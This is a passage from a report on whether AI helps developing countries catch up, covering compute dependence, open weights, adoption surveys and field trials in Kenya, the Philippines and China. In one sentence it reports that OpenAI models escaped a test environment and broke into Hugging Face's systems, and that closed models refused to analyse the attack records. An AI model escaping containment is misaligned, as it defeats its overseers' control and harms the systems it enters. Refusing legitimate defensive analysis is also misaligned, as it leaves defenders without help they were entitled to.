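To show the stakes, Imam and Temple changed the transition probabilities by hand and recalculated. In one case they assumed that AI raises upward movement everywhere, and in another that it mainly helps countries that already have strong capabilities.

| Scenario | Average wait in the lowest band | Share of countries there after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
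| No change | 44.0 years | 48% |
| AI's benefits spread broadly | 28.6 years | 34% |
| AI's benefits spread unequally | 58.8 years | 55% |

These numbers rest on assumptions about how much AI raises a country's chance of moving up. Nobody estimated that effect, so the table is not evidence that AI will have it, but it does give a sense of scale. The broad scenario would give every country roughly the mobility that better-educated countries have had since 1960. That would be a historic achievement, yet a third of countries would still be in the lowest band a century later.

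A simpler fear is that AI will favour rich countries because it makes skilled workers more productive and rich countries have more of them. Imam and Temple tested this separately and found that the direct effect was small. When they raised the pay advantage of skilled workers from 1.8 times to 3 times, better-educated countries gained a slight advantage only if the others stopped adding skills. If the others kept educating their people, the extra skills more than offset the effect. Imam and Temple see the danger in how well firms use skills and tools together, which the number of graduates doesn't measure.

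### Could AI lower the cost of learning?

The strongest objection to this argument is that AI can supply know-how, which tractors and the other technologies in the historical data could not. A mechanic in Kenya can now photograph a broken part, ask what has failed and get an explanation in Swahili. If a lack of know-how is what slows absorption, AI should raise φ directly, and the historical record would be a poor guide to its effects.

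Imam and Temple accept that AI would help countries converge if it lowered the costs of learning, validation, adaptation and implementation, and lowered them most where capability is weakest. A model can reduce some of these costs much more than others.

Learning is the easiest case, since language models explain and translate well. Adaptation is becoming easier too, because models now write working software, so a small firm can connect one to its own records without hiring a programmer. Open weights also let a local team change the model itself.

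Validation is harder, because a workshop without anyone like the Saltillo plant's quality engineer has no way to tell when a fluent report is wrong. The harm depends on the task. A user can check a spreadsheet formula against last month's figures, but a loan officer who follows bad credit advice may not find out for two years. Implementation is the least affected of the four. A model can recommend a new press or a different shift pattern, but somebody still has to raise the money and persuade the staff.

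The internet also made knowledge much easier to find, but there is no sign of faster escape from the lowest productivity band after 1995. One reply is that a search engine returned documents that readers had to understand and apply themselves, whereas a current model works on the user's own problem and can do part of the job. This difference is real, but data ending in 2015 are too old to show whether it speeds up that escape, and trials that measure how much AI speeds up one task don't measure how quickly a whole economy adopts new methods.

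A few capable organisations can learn to use AI on behalf of many others, which weakens the pessimists' case, especially where open weights are available. The equation leaves this out because it gives a country a single speed of absorption, as if every user had to master the technology. The mothers who text PROMPTS in Kenya need no knowledge of AI, because one team adapted a model and checks that it works. Similarly, a software company in Monterrey could sell hundreds of metalworking shops a tool already adapted to their customers' report formats and the local names for faults. The buyers would then share the cost of learning and adaptation, and most of the cost of validation. This works best when the product is nearly complete on delivery. Where the gain depends on each firm changing how it runs its shifts, records and machines, as it did with electric motors, every workshop still has to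 make those changes itself.

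## The case that borrowed models leave countries dependent

A software company in Monterrey that adapts one model for hundreds of workshops spreads the cost of learning, but it also makes all those workshops rely on the same foreign suppliers. A third group of writers starts from this problem. They think that the better a country absorbs AI, the more of its work would stop if the supply stopped. In their view, ownership of the chips, the models and the clouds (large data centres that rent out computers) therefore matters more than who may download the weights.

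Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) mapped where cloud companies keep their AI chips and divided the world into a "Compute North" and a "Compute South". According to the summary of this work in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), countries without their own AI computing are at a disadvantage in building, testing and regulating AI. Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) object to the word "open", because systems sold under that name still run on infrastructure that a few firms control. Advocates of national AI capacity conclude that a country should have its own data centres, models and perhaps chip factories.

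The supply chain is a strong starting point for this argument. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), the Dutch company ASML is uniquely important for the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC is central to making the chips, and NVIDIA sells both the leading designs and the software that most developers use with them. Open-weight models depend on the same supply chain. The World Bank adds that firms tend to give a technology away when this earns them more in related markets than it costs. For example, a company that rents out computers can profit from a free model because users need somewhere to run it.

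"Dependence" covers four problems, and open weights affect some more than others. A hypothetical health ministry in a lower-middle-income country illustrates the differences. Its chatbot answers questions about vaccination dates, symptoms and clinics.

### A foreign government or company can cut off access

In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, switched off its two most advanced models for every customer worldwide. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the US government had told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, on national security grounds. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and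 had no remedy under their contracts. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that access would start returning on 1 July.

The episode shows that access can end overnight, but it is weaker evidence of lasting harm. It lasted less than three weeks, and American customers lost the models too. The order also covered only two models, so a ministry using an older one to answer vaccination questions may not have noticed. Users who need the strongest model available, such as people defending networks against attack, have the most to lose. Even for network defenders, Woodward and Rogoyski call the danger a future one, because basic security failings still explain most successful break-ins.

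Open weights remove this dependency for the model itself, since nobody can recall a copy on the ministry's own disk. But if the ministry runs the model on a computer rented from a cloud company, that company or its home government can still close the account.

Renting inside the country may not solve this, because a foreign provider's home government can also claim authority over it. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of all investment and 56% of investment in projects with reported AI uses. Projects operated by domestic companies accounted for 11% of all investment. These are rough figures from public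 announcements up to 2024, and 36% of the investment had no identified operator.

A supplier can also have influence without cutting anyone off. The World Bank compares AI with genetically modified crops, where countries with closer ties to the European Union were more likely to ratify an international biosafety agreement early, while those closer to the United States moved slowly or stayed out. A country that relies on one power for trade and defence may likewise choose that power's AI without being threatened, and open weights do not change those ties.

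### Foreign firms set the prices

A ministry collects taxes in its own currency but pays for AI in dollars. If the currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the same bill costs 25% more in local currency. Speakers of languages with little digital text also pay more for each useful answer, according to research that Adan and colleagues cite.

Lock-in is a further risk. Once the ministry's software, records and staff training all fit one supplier, switching is expensive and the supplier can raise its price. The Center for Global Development's blog post on low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, lists costly lock-in among the problems that plagued government technology purchases even before AI. The World Bank warns that a company that owns several layers, from the cloud to the chat window, can bundle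 them and shut out rivals.

AI prices have fallen steeply so far, so buying at prices set abroad has been a good deal. The worry is that suppliers will raise prices once customers can no longer leave. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan cites an estimate that three providers handle about 88% of American companies' use of language models through direct software connections. The figure doesn't cover Kenya or Brazil, and Kostanyan works for Reflection, an AI company that signed an open letter on open weights and American leadership.

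Open weights reduce this dependency. The ministry can move the same model from one host to another, which limits what any host can charge. But it still pays for foreign chips or cloud services, so a fall in the local currency raises its costs.

### Foreign developers choose the values and languages

A developer decides which texts a model learns from, which answers its training rewards and which requests it should refuse. A country that adopts the model also adopts those choices. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to the World Economic Forum article, leading closed models would not analyse the records of the attack, because their safety rules treated the work as hacking. Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead. A ministry could have similar trouble if its chatbot refused to answer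 a question about drug doses that the national guidelines answer plainly.

With open weights, the ministry can fine-tune the model on its own guidelines and languages and change what it refuses. Finding and undoing what the model learned in its original training is much harder, particularly without the training data. The leading open models are mostly Chinese, which raises questions about censorship, though these matter less for a tool that gives vaccination dates than for a history tutor. Open weights reduce this dependency too, but only for a ministry with staff who can do this work.

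The ministry must also be able to tell whether the result is any good. *You cannot download a data centre* (Sadki, 2026) defines AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it relies on, as the ability to choose, leave and judge. Open weights help most with choosing and leaving. Judging requires tests, which take computers, money and staff. When Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international exercise on AI agents in 2025, its researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Swahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running any of the models. They also studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing, data or funding behind them were at most partly independent. The sample is small and comes from public documents,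 but it supports the claim that a country without computing power has trouble checking the AI it uses.

The same imbalance affects the rules for AI. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how developers build and test AI or how governments regulate it. According to *From Divide to Delivery*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, Washington, Brussels and Beijing are writing most of the frameworks for governing AI.

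A national model would not necessarily serve people better. The World Bank points out that data in many developing countries are scattered across agencies and split among dozens or hundreds of language communities, many of them too small to justify their own model. National officials may neglect those communities as much as a foreign company does.

### Skills and profits build up abroad

Engineers learn to build large models by building them, and ambitious researchers move to where that happens. Figures in the World Bank report imply that India had a net loss of about 200 leading AI researchers and inventors a month between 2011 and 2024. Brazil's net loss was about 19 a month, while the United States gained about 197. The pattern need not continue, since the American gain fell from about 325 in 2022 to 26 in 2025. Subscriptions and cloud bills also send money to the countries where the models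 are built. Companies with more users also collect more data to improve their products.

Open weights leave most of this dependency in place. The ministry no longer pays for the model, and its engineers learn to run and fine-tune it. But the knowledge needed to train the next model stays with the developer, and much of the profit on chips and cloud services still goes abroad.

### What stays foreign in the ministry's chatbot

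Suppose the ministry downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it and puts it into use. Sadki sums up its position: "You can download a model. You cannot download a data centre." The ministry now controls the weights, its medical guidelines and its patients' records if it keeps them on its own machines. Several other parts of the service remain under foreign control, and the effects of losing them would vary widely.

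| Part of the service | Who controls it | If the supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Newer versions of the model | The foreign developer | The chatbot gradually falls behind |
| Chips and the software that drives them | Mostly American and Asian companies | Machines the ministry owns keep running, but it can't replace or add to them |
| Rented cloud computers, if it uses them | Often an American or Chinese company | The chatbot stops at once |
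| A messaging app such as WhatsApp, if it uses one | Meta, an American company | Patients lose that channel at once |

The ministry can avoid the two sudden failures fairly cheaply by buying a server and offering the service by ordinary text message. It would still rely on foreign chips, but it would have months or years to respond if the supply stopped. A national chip industry or a home-grown model would add little protection for a service like this.

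### Should countries build their own?

Advocates of national capacity would reply that one chatbot is too small a test, because a single ministry server can't support a whole economy. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that infrastructure is the real constraint, since plans that cover only data and software assume unlimited, interchangeable computing. *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats the problem as one of managing interdependence in countries such as India. In its account, control over models depends on how well a country's data and computing work together, as well as on what it spends on the models. The World Bank concedes that building at home is rational for a country that wants to reduce dependence, and that it may help the country move into more valuable parts of the industry.

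The World Bank nevertheless thinks that pursuing AI sovereignty can become a "development trap". A local data centre still needs foreign chips and software, and a new chip factory struggles to match the scale of established ones. Data centres also provoke local opposition, as they have in Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. A government that has staked its reputation on a national data centre can't move the project to another country, as a private developer could. When many countries build separate systems, each also loses the savings of a large shared market, which raises the cost of self-sufficiency for all of them.

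Most countries cannot afford to keep up. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of the leading edge multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year, so a country that matched the leaders today would need 4 to 12 times as much money to match them two years later. Even the leaders are not self-sufficient, since American chip designers depend on Asian factories, which depend on foreign equipment.

In the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026), David Grigorian also warns that public debt is already high across much of the developing world and that governments often measure the full cost of AI industrial policies poorly. The cost of tax breaks is hard to track because uncollected revenue need not appear as spending. India, for example, has offered foreign cloud companies and data-centre operators a tax holiday until 2047. Grigorian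 recommends that governments improve governance and make it easier for businesses to use AI. But a tax holiday for foreign operators is a poor example of national capacity, because it brings data centres into the country but may leave foreign firms in control of them.

Dependent countries have some bargaining power. Once a foreign company has built a data centre, it can't easily move it, so the host government can press for better terms. Investors know this, and the World Bank expects them to respond by committing less or asking for higher returns. Minerals give less leverage than their importance suggests. Guinea has the world's largest reserves of bauxite, an ore whose processing also yields gallium, which is used in chips. But in 2022 it sent 81.5% of its bauxite exports to China, which refines 99% of the world's gallium.

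Much of the disagreement comes from leaving "national capacity" undefined. Woodward and Rogoyski think a country can realistically control where its models run, how it deploys them, what happens to its data and which rules apply, but that only a handful of states can realistically train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The World Bank's objections are strongest against trying to train frontier models and weak against a ministry owning a few servers. The World Bank is probably right that missing complements matter more than geopolitics for a country that uses little AI, because it has little to lose from a cut-off. This becomes less true as hospitals, banks and tax offices come to rely on the same few suppliers.

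### Shared regional computing

The World Bank recommends a middle path between full self-sufficiency and full dependence. Countries would use open models, buy from several suppliers whose products work together, and bargain as coalitions. Woodward and Rogoyski add pooled regional capability and negotiated guarantees of access. Together, these ideas point to open models running on computers that neighbouring countries own jointly.

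Sharing AI servers saves money because they cost almost as much idle as busy. Suppose five health ministries each need a fifth of one server's capacity. If each buys its own, each server sits idle four-fifths of the time. If they share, they need one server and a spare, which cuts the purchase cost by 60%. The group would also negotiate for chips as a larger customer, and it could afford engineers whom a single ministry could not. CSIS wants the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help pay for AI infrastructure in developing countries, which might make such projects affordable for poorer members.

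A shared machine is politically harder than a shared model such as Latam-GPT. Every member can keep a copy of the model's weights, but the machine has to be in one country, whose courts and police have power over it. The other members would depend on a neighbour instead of Washington or Beijing, and they could have disputes with that neighbour too. A workable agreement would reserve a share of capacity for each member and keep a second site in another country. Each ministry should also store its own copy of the fine-tuned weights, so that it could move to a rented cloud if the host shut it out.

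## How much people and firms already use AI

How much a country could gain from AI, or lose if its access were cut off, depends partly on how much its people and firms already use it. The optimists expect use to spread fast, and Imam and Temple expect it to spread faster than the gains from it. Data now show how widely and how deeply people and firms use AI, though the same data can look encouraging or bleak depending on the denominator.

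### ChatGPT visits, in total and per person

Middle-income countries made more than 40% of all visits to ChatGPT in April 2025, according to the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025), with India, Brazil, Indonesia and Viet Nam among the heaviest users. Only about one in twenty internet users in middle-income countries used ChatGPT that month.

Liu, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, show how both can be true. They took estimates from Semrush, a company that tracks web traffic, and split each country group's use into two parts:

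visits per internet user = share of internet users who use ChatGPT × visits per ChatGPT user

| Country group, April 2025 | Internet users who use ChatGPT | Monthly visits per ChatGPT user | Monthly visits per internet user |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-income | 24.3% | 8.0 | 1.95 |
| Upper-middle-income | 5.8% | 7.8 | 0.45 |
| Lower-middle-income | 4.7% | 8.2 | 0.38 |
| Low-income | 0.7% | 12.4 | 0.08 |

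Middle-income countries' total is large because their populations are large. These figures imply that they have about three-quarters of the world's internet users. Per internet user, the lower-middle-income group made about a fifth as many visits as the high-income group. Almost all of this gap arises because a smaller share of internet users in the lower-middle-income group use ChatGPT, since those who use it visit about eight times a month in the high-, upper-middle- and lower-middle-income groups alike.

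That equality probably makes middle-income countries look further along than they are. When only one person in twenty has taken up a tool, the first users are likely to be the keenest, and later ones may use it less. People can also use a tool more as they gain practice. In Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, people who tried the telephone service Ask Viamo Anything typically began with a single round of conversation on one or two topics. The World Bank reports that after five to ten calls they held about five rounds on three to five topics. But callers who found the service useless had presumably stopped calling by then.

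Visits from middle-income countries roughly doubled between April 2024 and April 2025, from 912 million a month to 1.8 billion. Visits from high-income countries grew faster, from 1.1 billion to 2.5 billion, so the middle-income share of the total fell from about 44% to 41%. Optimists quote the 2023 share, which was half.

The table overstates the gap, for three reasons. The largest is that the upper-middle-income figure includes China's internet users, few of whom can appear in Semrush's ChatGPT data. If half the group's internet users are Chinese and none appear in the data, the rate in the group's other countries is about 12%, half the high-income rate instead of a quarter. Second, the data count a person once for each device, which inflates the rich countries' figure most. Third, Semrush captures only part of the traffic inside phone apps, which probably matters more where a phone is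 people's only computer. Even so, the true lower-middle-income rate would have to be several times the measured 4.7% to match the rich countries' rate.

### A newer count of people

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) has more recent data than the April 2025 ChatGPT figures, and it counts users of any generative AI product (one that produces text, images or other content). It estimates that 24.7% of working-age people in the "Global North" and 14.1% in the "Global South" used such products in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9% and 13.1% in the first half.

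Adoption rates in the North and the South both grew by about 8% relative to their starting levels, so the North's rate stayed at 1.75 times the South's. Because the North started higher, its rate rose by more percentage points (1.8 against 1.0), which widened the gap. Microsoft describes this as adoption growing nearly twice as fast in the North, which is true only in percentage points.

The gap is much narrower in Microsoft's data than in the ChatGPT data, partly because the threshold for counting as a user is lower. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* measures the share of people who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who tried a chatbot once counts the same as a programmer who uses one all day. The Global South is also a looser category than the World Bank's income groups, combining low-income countries with much richer ones.

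Microsoft also links the growth of DeepSeek's chatbot, particularly in Africa, to its accessibility. Liu and colleagues estimate that middle-income countries, including China, made 56% of visits to DeepSeek in April 2025. Without visits from China, the share was about 45%, only slightly above the 41% for ChatGPT, so outside China DeepSeek had not yet attracted a very different public from ChatGPT's. These figures cover visits to DeepSeek's own online service, so they don't show how many people ran the weights themselves.

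### What the World Bank found when it asked firms

The best evidence on firms comes from the World Bank Enterprise Survey on AI Adoption, which Elwyn Davies, David Francis and colleagues analysed in *Adopting Fast and Slow*, a background paper for the World Bank's report on AI. Interviewers asked the same questions of 4,205 firms: 1,355 in India, 777 in Nigeria, 603 in Mexico, 392 in the United States and about 360 each in Jordan, Kenya and Thailand. All were formal businesses with at least five employees.

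The optimists' best evidence is when firms began using AI. Fewer than 5% of firms in Kenya and Nigeria used it in 2022. By 2025 about 40% did, the same share as in the United States. With samples of this size, a gap of up to about seven percentage points between Kenya and the United States could be due to chance, but a gap that small would not change the overall conclusion.

These figures come from asking firms when they first started using any AI technology, so the share can only rise and includes firms that have since stopped.

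The gaps were larger when interviewers asked about recent use. In this table, an "agent" is AI that carries out a series of steps on its own. The six middle-income countries have equal weight, so Jordan counts as much as India.

| Share of firms in 2026 using | Firm size | United States | Six middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 5 to 19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbots | 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
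| Agents or automated workflows | 5 to 19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automated workflows | 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

Small firms in the six countries are not far behind small American firms in using AI. Larger firms are far behind their American counterparts, and the gap is widest in the more demanding uses. Firms with 20 or more workers in these countries are no more likely to use agents or automated workflows than American firms with fewer than 20.

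The Saltillo bracket plant, with 120 workers, would be in the larger group. About one in four such firms has adopted a chatbot. About one in seven has reached something like the next stage, where software connects to the plant's defect records and does part of the job unprompted.

Differences in basic office technology don't explain this. Davies and colleagues measured digital readiness by whether firms have a website, a messaging app and standard software, and found that larger firms in the six countries trail their American counterparts by only 6 percentage points. The gap is 24 percentage points for adopting any AI, and 48 points on an index of how sophisticated a firm's AI use is, where large American firms score 100.

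The survey data fit two remaining explanations. Larger firms in middle-income countries may lack the managers and well-kept records that automation needs, as Imam and Temple would expect. Or they may have less reason to automate, because clerks cost less in Nairobi than in Chicago. If the second explanation is right, some of the gap is a sensible response to local wages, and a government that tried to close that part would waste money.

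The commonest uses are similar to those of office workers anywhere. Firms summarise information, write, analyse data, translate, deal with customers and develop software.

Adoption does not simply follow income. Firms in Kenya and Nigeria report using AI at rates close to those of American firms, while firms in Mexico and Thailand, which are richer countries, report much lower rates. One possible reason is that formal firms with five or more workers are a more select group in Kenya than in Mexico. Another is that a business needs very little to start using a chatbot. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep their books mainly by hand use AI, mostly chatbots on a phone. This supports the optimists' claim that firms can begin without modern systems. But a firm with paper records has little for an automated workflow to connect to, so it may not move beyond chatbots for a long time.

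### Which firms adopt, and what stops the others

In the six countries, firms with above-median management practices, such as setting targets and checking whether staff meet them, are 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than firms below the median. That is a big difference, given that only 20% of firms use chatbots. Exporters, more productive firms, and firms that have recently introduced new products or spent money on research also tend to use AI more, and in more advanced ways. Another background paper for the World Bank found much higher adoption among firms that already had tools such as cloud computing.

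These are correlations, and Davies and colleagues tested each characteristic separately, controlling only for the firm's country and sector. A well-run exporter with a research budget appears in several of the comparisons, so we can't tell from them which trait matters most. The pattern still fits Cohen and Levinthal's idea that firms need prior knowledge to use new knowledge. If AI raises productivity, it will do so at first mainly in firms that are already ahead.

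Firms name cost and lack of knowledge as main reasons for not using AI, and there is some evidence that lack of knowledge actually holds them back. When organisers of a programme for start-ups in middle- and high-income countries showed participants how other firms had used AI successfully, adoption rose by 44%. Start-ups that join such programmes are unusually eager, so the effect on a family-owned wholesaler would probably be smaller.

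Open-weight models can lower the price of using AI, but being able to download one doesn't help a manager who doesn't know what AI would do for the business.

Some firms may also be right to wait, because the tools are improving and getting cheaper, and a system bought this year may be obsolete next year. Interviewers asked firms how much more they expected AI to let them produce with the same staff in three years. American firms expected 3% more if the technology develops slowly and 8% more if it develops fast. Firms in the six countries expected 2% and 21%. Such a wide range makes it reasonable to delay an expensive purchase, but it is hardly a reason to avoid a cheap chatbot.

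### Firms with investors behind them

In June 2025, the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, surveyed more than 2,200 companies in over 85 countries. All were backed by the IFC or by private equity and venture capital funds in which it invests. According to the World Bank's *How AI travels*, about 40% used AI. Nearly a quarter of those surveyed used it both internally and in their products or services, 9% only internally, and 7% only in their products or services.

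Of the firms that describe their industry as primarily technology, 64% used AI, compared with 16% of the rest. The overall figure of 40% implies that about half the companies in the sample were technology firms, far more than in any real economy. If technology firms made up one in twenty, as they might in a more ordinary sample, the same rates would give an average of 18%.

AI use varied with a firm's age as well as its sector. Only 10% of firms founded before 2000 used AI, compared with more than half of those founded after 2015. This partly supports Lin's argument about latecomers. But newer firms in this sample are also more likely to be software companies, and the World Bank doesn't separate the effect of age from that of industry. Among traditional businesses, 38% of professional services firms used AI, compared with 3% to 20% of firms in other sectors.

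Sub-Saharan Africa and the Middle East had the lowest adoption in the IFC survey, but Kenya and Nigeria had the highest among the middle-income countries in the Enterprise Survey. Different samples can easily produce conflicting results like these, so neither result is enough to rank regions with confidence.

### Why adoption rates disagree

Survey estimates for rich countries vary even more. The World Bank's earlier figure for firms in advanced economies was 8%, while the Enterprise Survey found about 40% in the United States. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports 78% for the United States and 69% across the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Its figures come from a survey of nearly 6,000 chief executives and senior finance managers between November 2025 and January 2026.

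The surveys differ in what counts as AI, which firms they cover and who answers. Countries can be compared safely only when the same researchers ask similar firms the same questions, which is the main strength of the Enterprise Survey. The gap between the IFC's 40% and the NBER's 69%, for example, reflects differences between the samples more than differences between the countries.

In the NBER survey, executives in rich countries spent only about an hour and a half a week using AI. American firms are ahead in adoption and in automating work, but most firms in rich countries were still at an early stage when surveyed. AI has not yet transformed the economies that late starters are trying to catch up with.

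### Who and what the figures leave out

The firm surveys leave out most of the workforce in many middle-income countries. More than half of workers in low- and lower-middle-income countries are self-employed, and the Enterprise Survey excludes them along with unregistered firms. In India, it also leaves out farming, finance, schools and hospitals (World Bank, 2026). Interviewers telephoned Indian firms in March and April 2026 and spoke only to businesses that had completed a longer interview in the previous round. The statisticians reweighted the answers to correct for firms that dropped out, but reweighting can't correct for sectors the survey excludes.

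A self-employed tailor in Lagos who asks a chatbot how to price a dress appears in data on individuals but not in data on firms. The individual data record that she opened ChatGPT, but not whether she used it for work. The World Bank acknowledges that it can't separate casual use from use that makes people more productive. Visits per user, the closest thing to a measure of how deeply people use AI, would count a teenager's homework and an accountant's monthly reports the same way.

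Semrush's web data omit models that people run themselves, because using a downloaded model on a company's own machine doesn't involve visiting an AI website. For the question of open weights, this is the largest gap in the data. The data also omit AI inside other software and firms that connect their systems directly to a provider's model. The Kenyan mothers who text PROMPTS therefore use a language model without being counted as AI users. Workers at the Saltillo plant would also go uncounted if they used an open-weight model on an office computer.

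Liu and colleagues expect this hidden use to grow quickly, but nobody has measured it systematically. Self-hosting could be most common in poorer countries, where subscriptions in dollars are expensive, or in richer ones, where more firms have engineers and suitable machines. Low use of ChatGPT in a country is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models have failed there, and usage data doesn't show that they have succeeded either.

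### A delay or a lasting gap

The figures support the optimists on how quickly AI is first used, at least among formal firms, and Imam and Temple on what happens next. Kenyan and Nigerian firms took about three years to reach the American rate for trying AI. But only 10% of firms in the six countries use agents or automated workflows, compared with 24% of American firms. The gap in ChatGPT use between rich and middle-income countries also widened in the year to April 2025.

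Part of the gap arises because fewer jobs in poorer countries involve work that AI can do, regardless of how capable firms are. The share of jobs that AI could in principle affect is about three times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT. For low- and middle-income countries together, the World Bank attributes about a third of the smaller expected productivity gain to the kinds of jobs people do and two-thirds to lower adoption. The difference in jobs may matter more in upper-middle-income countries outside China, where the corrected gap in ChatGPT use is only about twofold.

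The surveys can't yet show whether heavier use in middle-income countries is late or will stay low. If it is late, the share of firms using agents in Mexico or India should rise over the next few years much as chatbot use did in Kenya. If Comin and Mestieri's historical pattern holds, American firms will meanwhile have moved further ahead. In the World Bank's main scenario for individuals, which assumes that AI spreads much as the internet did, use in low- and middle-income countries rises more than tenfold between 2025 and 2035. The gap with high-income countries still widens from 24 percentage points to 46.

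## What field studies show about productivity

Usage figures show who has started using AI, but not whether it makes them more productive. To measure that, researchers compare similar people with and without the tool. In a randomised trial, they assign the tool by lottery, so later differences between the two groups come from the tool or from chance. The main studies from middle-income countries cover office work, small businesses and public services.

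| Setting | Participants | Model | Length | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software support, mainly the Philippines | 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 got the tool | Early GPT, fine-tuned | Several months from late 2020 | 15% more problems solved per hour |
| Online-shopping support, China | 5,940 agents | Based on Qwen | Four weeks in 2024 | Chats 1.1% shorter, ratings 1.2% higher |
| Small businesses, Kenya | 640 owners | GPT-4 | Two months | None detectable |
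| Primary-care clinics, Kenya | 39,849 patient visits | GPT-4o | A few months in 2025 | 16% fewer diagnostic errors |
| Maths tutoring, Ghana | About 1,000 pupils | Rori | Eight months | Test scores up 0.37 standard deviations |
| English tutoring, Nigeria | Several hundred pupils | GPT-4 | Six weeks | English scores up 0.23 standard deviations |
| Monsoon forecasts, Telangana, India | 250 villages | Weather forecast, not a language model | One season | Farmers changed what they planted and spent |

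Ghana and Nigeria are lower-middle-income countries, like India and Kenya. The Philippines is close to the boundary between the lower-middle and upper-middle groups.

### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), the best-known study of AI in the workplace, 89% of the workers were outside the United States, although the study is usually cited as evidence about an American company. The workers gave technical support by text chat to small American businesses that used the company's software. The study followed them while the company introduced an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The assistant's developer had fine-tuned a GPT model on the company's past chats, labeled by outcome and by whether the agent was a top performer.

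Agents with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The gain was about 30% for the least skilled and least experienced, and agents with two months' experience did as well with the tool as agents with more than six months' experience did without it. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly. Agents kept some of the improvement when the system failed and offered no suggestions, so they seem to have learned from it. Their English also became more fluent, especially outside the United States.

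The company randomised only a small pilot, although the World Bank lists this study as a randomised trial. After the pilot, managers decided who joined each training session. The agents who got the tool had already been solving more problems per hour (2.0) than those who never got it (1.7). Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared each agent's change over time with that of colleagues who didn't yet have the tool, which removes the effect of lasting differences in ability. The comparison would still be biased if managers had picked people who were about to improve, but training places depended mainly on the trainers' time and on keeping enough staff on shift.

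Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, ran a four-week randomised experiment on its shopping site Taobao with customer-service agents who had been in the job for less than a year (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). An AI assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents used its suggestions in only about a fifth of their chats, and 18% of those with access never used it. Customers gave slightly better ratings, and agents identified problems 7.9% faster. But customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem, so agents were not solving more of the problems.

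At Taobao too, weaker customer service agents gained most from the AI tool. The best fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers who had to come back. Agents there handle several chats at once, and the best ones spent longer away from each conversation when they used the tool. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted routines that already worked well.

### Business advice in Kenya

In Kenya, AI widened the gap between strong and weak performers. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 small-business owners. About half got unlimited use of a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, and the rest got a standard business guide. The assistant answered each question with three to five suggestions and was instructed to avoid advice few Kenyan shops could follow, such as raising venture capital.

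Over the next two months the assistant had no detectable effect on the average owner's revenue and profits. Owners whose businesses were performing below the median at the start did about 8% worse than similar owners without the assistant, while those above the median did about 15% better. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the lower-performing group did nearly 10% worse.

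In this study, the evidence that successful owners gained is weaker than the evidence that less successful owners lost, though people often summarise it as showing that only successful owners gained. Chance alone would produce a gain that large about 7% of the time, and a loss as large as the less successful owners' under 1% of the time. The difference between the two groups is also unlikely to be chance. The World Bank describes the assistant in its summary as successful except among less profitable businesses, but omits the finding that the average effect was close to zero.

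Owners of strong and weak businesses asked similar questions and got similar advice. A program that Otis and colleagues trained to tell the two groups apart by their messages did no better than guessing. The groups differed in which suggestions they followed. Weaker owners with the assistant were more likely to mention cutting prices or buying advertising, which cost money if few new customers come. Stronger owners made changes that suited their own business. One found other sources of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafé.

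This explanation is plausible but tentative, since the researchers looked through the texts after they knew the main result. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues had attributed the weaker owners' losses to asking about harder problems. The participants were also unusual for small traders. They had answered a Facebook advertisement, and the median owner was 26 with a college degree.

### Checked answers and open advice

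The support agents and the Kenyan owners could all ignore the AI's suggestions, but the owners' suggestions were harder to judge. A support agent deals with one problem at a time, using suggestions based on a record of which replies had worked. If a suggested fix fails, the customer usually says so within minutes. A Kenyan owner received about 24 suggestions over two months, on subjects from pricing to raising chickens, and had to choose among them. An owner who cuts prices may not know for weeks whether the cut raised profits, and by then other things have changed too.

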